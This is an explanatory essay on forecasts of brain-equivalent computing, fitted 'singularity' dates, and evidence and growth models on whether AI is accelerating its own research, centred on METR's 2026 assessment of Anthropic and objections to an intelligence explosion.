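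At the average price buyers paid in late 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips performed about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That was 1/100 to 1/50 of Kurzweil's target, two years after the later of his dates. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data, reached 1/40 to 1/20 of the target. An H100 is about 30 times slower on 32-bit numbers, so measuring with those would widen the gap by a similar factor.

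How well a prediction has fared depends on the estimate used for the brain's computing power. The last column assumes that computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the average pace from 2016 to 2025.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | What $1,000 bought in late 2025 | Year $1,000 buys one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier | 10¹³ | 20 brains | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2 brains | 2024 |
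| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1/5 of a brain | 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/50 to 1/100 | 2035 to 2037 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 1/500 | 2041 |

The forecast will be at least twelve years late by Kurzweil's own estimate, but by Moravec's it came true about a year after 2023. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, which was correct by his count of operations.

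At 1.7 years per doubling, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than six years, because a factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings. This makes such forecasts look more precise than the neuroscience behind them. A slower doubling time can shift the date more than a bad estimate of the brain, especially for distant dates. On Kurzweil's list, $1,000 buys the computing power of the whole human race in 2049. For ten billion people, that requires 40 doublings from the level of late 2025, or one every seven months. At 1.7 years each, they would take until about 2093.

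A brain-sized computer needs memory as well as speed. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store about 100 trillion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of fast memory, so storing one brain would take 1,250 H100s, although a single H100 equals 20 brains by his estimate of speed. Moravec had observed that computers had about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second. AI chips have far less memory relative to their speed, so a forecast based on memory would have failed badly, even though his forecast based on speed succeeded.

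A computer as fast as the brain also needs the right software. In machine learning, developers create software by training, and Carlsmith stresses that training requires running a system very many times. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games of Go. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took as many operations as a brain performing 10¹⁵ a second would complete in about 16,000 years. The arrival of human-level AI therefore depends more on the cost of training than on the date when $1,000 buys a computer as fast as the brain.

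### What Kurzweil expects in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, are predictions about what machines and people will be able to do. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of his law of accelerating returns, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He predicts that by 2045, the year of his "singularity", people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. Computerwoche describes 2045 as the point when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

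Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives the dates 2029 and 2045. By then he was telling The Guardian that intelligence would grow a millionfold by 2045, with tiny robots entering the brain through its capillaries. That is a thousand times less than the billionfold growth he had forecast earlier for the same date, a difference of about ten doublings. If 2045 had come from a growth curve for intelligence, a change that large should have moved the date. Nobody can plot such a curve to check, because intelligence of this kind has no agreed unit.

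In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* quoted Kurzweil, now an adviser to the brain-computer interface company Subsense, as saying that AI is a way for people to expand who they are and that this expansion will be exponential. The quotation includes no dates.

The missed price forecast does not rule out the prediction for 2029, because AI developers can spend far more than $1,000 on a machine. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2020, at least 20 times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. xAI's Colossus reached 10,000 times that estimate in 2025. The prediction for 2029 depends on software. Read literally, it will be wrong if there is any ordinary human task that no AI can do at the end of that year.

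### A singularity on a Tuesday

A deliberately absurd forecast from February 2026 shows how much a fitted date can depend on the choice of data. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, the programmer Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
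- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

For each measure, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas that reach infinity on different dates and looked for a date that fitted better than those before and after it. Four of the five measures had no such date, because the fit kept improving as the date moved later. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is almost a straight line, so these measures were growing roughly linearly. Only the count of papers had a best date, which was in 2034. When Pedersen removed that series, the estimated date jumped to the last one the program was allowed to try. Three of the exam scores turned out to be wrong, but correcting them did not change the date.

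Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement accelerated, but the fits do not show that the machines' rate was constant. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not approach infinity however fast the models improved. The Copilot series has only two points, and a hyperbola of this kind can pass through both. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents compound growth.

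The paper count may not be hyperbolic either, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and stands at 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 2 and 4. The hyperbola

x = 24 / (8 − t) − 2

passes through all three points and stays within about 1% of the true curve between them. It becomes infinite in year 8, when the quantity will in fact be 16. If an analyst repeats the exercise two years later with the latest three points, the infinity moves to year 10. A short series of steady compound growth can therefore always produce a singularity a few years ahead.

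### What a fitted infinity can show

One useful test is to repeat the fit as new data arrive. The predicted date stays roughly fixed if growth is hyperbolic, but keeps moving later if growth is exponential. Another test is to compare how well a hyperbola and an exponential fit the data. Population passes both tests for the three centuries up to 2000. Its doubling time shrank, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date was a reasonable summary of that history.

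A predicted date also limits how long the trend can continue. Von Foerster's formula correctly implied that population growth would leave its historical path before November 2026, but it didn't indicate how. Starvation, overcrowding or smaller families would each have broken the trend, with very different consequences.

Yakovenko tried to get more out of the curve by replacing the infinity with a peak:

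N = C / √((t0 − t)² + τ²)

Here τ sets the width of the peak, and he estimated it at 32 years. The formula follows the hyperbola closely at first, then bends away and reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 (t0). But the timing of the peak and the decline after it come from the choice of formula. Because t0 − t is squared, population must fall after 2030 exactly as it rose before. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths instead of fitting a single curve, puts the peak more than fifty years later and two billion people higher. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at even half its average growth since 2012 it will pass Yakovenko's maximum in early 2027.

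## Whether AI now speeds up its own improvement

In games, forecasting and AI, each equal improvement has tended to require multiplying computing power by the same factor, so compound growth in computing has produced steady gains. Those gains would speed up if AI systems took over enough of the research that improves them. In November 2026, METR concluded that this had probably begun at Anthropic, although Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence.

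### What ten times the computing buys

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with performance in five fields. The table shows the gain that came with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | a third of a degree more accurate |
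| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate of wells up 43 percentage points |

From 1957 to 2019, chess programs used 38% more computing each year and gained 37.6 Elo points a year. If a tenfold increase in computing is worth 242 points, enough to score about 80% against the weaker program, the added computing was worth 34 points a year. But algorithms also improved over those decades, so some of the 34 points may be due to them. A modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with far more computing.

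Oil exploration also gets harder over time. Companies drill the easy wells first, so BP's success rate falls 14 points a year if its computing power doesn't grow. BP needs about 2.1 times as much computing power every year to keep the rate constant.

In all five fields, steady compound growth in computing power adds about the same amount of performance each year. Performance improves faster only if the growth rate of computing power rises or if something else, such as better algorithms, contributes more.

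### Two measures of AI capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. Like Elo, it rises by the same number of points each time computing is multiplied by the same factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. A constant yearly gain in points corresponds to compound growth, and a rising yearly gain would indicate acceleration.

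Epoch AI found that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate went from roughly 8 points a year to 15 and has since stayed between 14 and 16, depending on the dates compared, so growth sped up once and then held steady for about two years.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, also began to grow faster, after doubling about every seven months since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or tenfold growth a year, and later estimates are closer to four months. The post warns that METR measures only coding tasks, which AI companies focus on. By spring 2026 the best models could complete tasks of 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks too short to measure these models reliably, so the series can't show whether growth sped up again during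 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

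METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which includes unreleased models. It found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this result.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The 1.4 estimate fits better with Epoch AI's index, which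 showed no new acceleration up to September 2026.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change, because compute growth had not sped up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this split, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

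### A second step, or a continuing rise?

Anthropic's progress is still accelerating only if its rate has kept rising since October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Estimates of the speed-up have risen with newer models. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave 1.5 or more, the documentation for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's estimate with the internal models is 1.9. This pattern is consistent with a rising slope, but METR's interval includes all three numbers, and a year of scores from a handful of models is too little to show whether the slope is rising. The apparent rise also depends heavily on the unreleased models that Anthropic finished training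 between July and October.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reframed this argument as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

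Writers now call the process recursive self-improvement, but disagree about what counts. In a research note, METR (2026) found that some use the term for any help that AI gives to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Under the first definition, a company can truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has begun even if growth is not accelerating.

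Good's conclusion does not follow from the existence of feedback alone, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search. The formula that linked transistor counts to research effort can be extended to show the condition. Let A now be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Let R be research output:

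growth rate of A = k·R / A^β

R = h·A^ρ

As before, β measures how quickly progress gets harder, and k is a constant. The new terms are h, which stands for everything people supply, including researchers and computers, and ρ, which measures how much better AI adds to research. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of A = k·h·A^(ρ − β)

If h stays fixed, growth accelerates only when ρ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. For transistors, research productivity fell despite better design tools, so ρ was not greater than β.

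### One case on each side

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. If so, each doubling of efficiency has doubled the research output needed to keep efficiency growing at the same pace (β = 1). A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index, the same as a doubling of training compute. Growth therefore accelerates if those 4.5 points more than double research output. For that, each point must raise output by more than about 17%, which the paper gives as a logarithmic rate of 15%.

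The paper estimates the actual gain from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that is true, productivity rose by only 9% per point. The table compares this with a hypothetical 22%, starting from a six-month doubling time and holding staff and computers constant.

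| | 9% per point | 22% per point |
|---|---|---|
| Research output after efficiency doubles | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Output needed to keep the same pace | 2 times | 2 times |
| Length of the next doubling | 1.35 times the last | 0.81 times the last |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 8, 11, 15 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 |

In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months. Real progress would drop below this pace before then, because ρ would fall as researchers used up the easy improvements or ran short of computers for experiments.

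Using the lower figure, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", although they appear to be strengthening. The calculation is rough because they have almost no direct evidence on how much an extra point of capability adds to research, and they assume that every point between the two models added the same amount. If AI was of little use at first and became very useful later, the latest points could add much more than the average.

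### How a weak loop can still double the pace

Staff and computers do not stay constant in practice. If h grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at

g / (β − ρ)

With β at 1 and no help from AI, efficiency grows at rate g. The 9% figure gives a ρ of 0.56, which raises the growth rate to a steady 2.3g. A feedback loop can therefore make progress much faster without making it accelerate for long. Growth speeds up while ρ is rising, then settles at the new rate once ρ levels off below β.

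METR's result is compatible with such a loop. Suppose efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. By the paper's conversion, efficiency then adds about 7 points a year and training compute about 10. If training compute kept adding 10 points, efficiency would have to add about 22, roughly three times as many as before, for the total to grow 1.9 times as fast. A ρ of 0.68 in the formula is enough to produce that increase. This calculation mixes two versions of the index and attributes the whole change to AI, but it shows that the pace can double without ρ being above 1.

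The same arithmetic shows how close the threshold could be. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.68 makes efficiency grow just over 1.5 times as fast, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes efficiency grow five times as fast. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in their note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

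If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took people no time, and they spent the time saved on more of the same research, output would rise to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times its earlier level, which is less than a doubling. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly routine tasks.

Anthropic's estimate in August was higher than 1.35. In its public risk report, the company said AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic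 risks but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a stronger claim than the one in his company's public report. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for developers to slow down. The two accounts may be factually consistent, since recursive self-improvement can begin long before it doubles the pace of research.

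Most other measures count activity or rely on what staff say about themselves:

- **Code.** In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output if each line is as useful as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.
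- **Self-reports.** Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.
- **Spending.** A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

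Self-reports tend to overstate research output. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value, because people use AI to do extra tasks quickly that they would otherwise have skipped. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Even if a self-reported twelvefold gain in personal productivity were accurate, research output would rise by less, because research also needs computing for experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments used about 90% of research computing and final training runs used 10%.

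Growth in spending also makes any acceleration harder to interpret. A researcher who uses $600 of AI a day has more research input than one who uses $50. Faster progress may therefore come partly from better models and partly from buying more AI labour, and spending on that labour can't keep growing at the same rate.

Google executives have made similar claims with fewer numbers. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying on 28 October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and release of models. The post also reports that OpenAI rated a new model's capability for AI self-improvement as "High" in November. Neither statement includes a growth rate that outsiders could compare with earlier years.

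### Objections to an explosion

The technologist Ramez Naam argues that the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply only 1.8 times.

The distance to the threshold depends heavily on how useful AI is, which nobody has measured well, and different estimates could produce a gap of this size. The 1.8 is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. If that smaller gain is spread over the same 16 points of capability, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger to reach the threshold, close to Naam's range.

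Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments: that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last, and that further progress needs exponentially more money and computing. Naam also wrote in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November report weakens this last argument, at least for one company's unreleased models, but has little bearing on the argument about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive.

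Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. The gains from such agents can look like the start of an explosion and then stop. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total computing to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it a million times as efficient raises the gain to only about 2-fold, because the other process still uses as much computing as before (Amdahl's law). Growth can resume if AI later learns to improve the second process.

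Training compute could be another bottleneck. Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones, so researchers may need ever larger training runs to benefit from new ideas. In an extreme version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals T·min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until T grows.

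The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving famous problems in 2026. Persistence and wide knowledge let AI find many results that people had missed. The comparison works best for tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. Testing a new design for a large model can require an expensive training run, so AI gets fewer attempts. METR nevertheless saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

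Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. If the capabilities index rises in step with effective compute, METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies that the growth rate of the company's effective compute had almost doubled by October 2026.

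In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at around mid-2028. Clark had earlier given a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. After METR's report, thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasts are about when AI will reach a level of ability, and whether growth accelerates after that still depends on whether ρ exceeds β.

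### Slower loops through money and chips

Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since its revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's only 3- to 4-fold.

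AI can also help design the chips it runs on. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Other researchers later disputed whether the program did better than existing software. Arranging blocks is also only one step in designing a chip. If it takes three months of a two-year project, eliminating it would shorten the project by an eighth.

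Faster design could still matter, because most of Nvidia's past gains came from design and a new design does not have to wait years for a new manufacturing process. Many of those gains cannot be repeated, however. Better software can even run on chips already installed, so an AI system that improves training code can benefit within days or weeks.

A fixed delay also changes what kind of growth is possible. Suppose the growth rate of computing power depends on the computers available τ years earlier:

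growth rate of x at time t = k·x(t − τ)^e

With no delay, an initial growth rate of 40% a year and e at 0.1, x becomes infinite after 29.7 years. If the delay τ is instead six years, and growth stays at 40% until the first improved computers arrive, then by year 30 x has grown about 5 million-fold and is doubling in under nine months. Growth keeps accelerating, but x never becomes infinite, because the growth rate in each six-year period depends only on computers that existed in the previous period.
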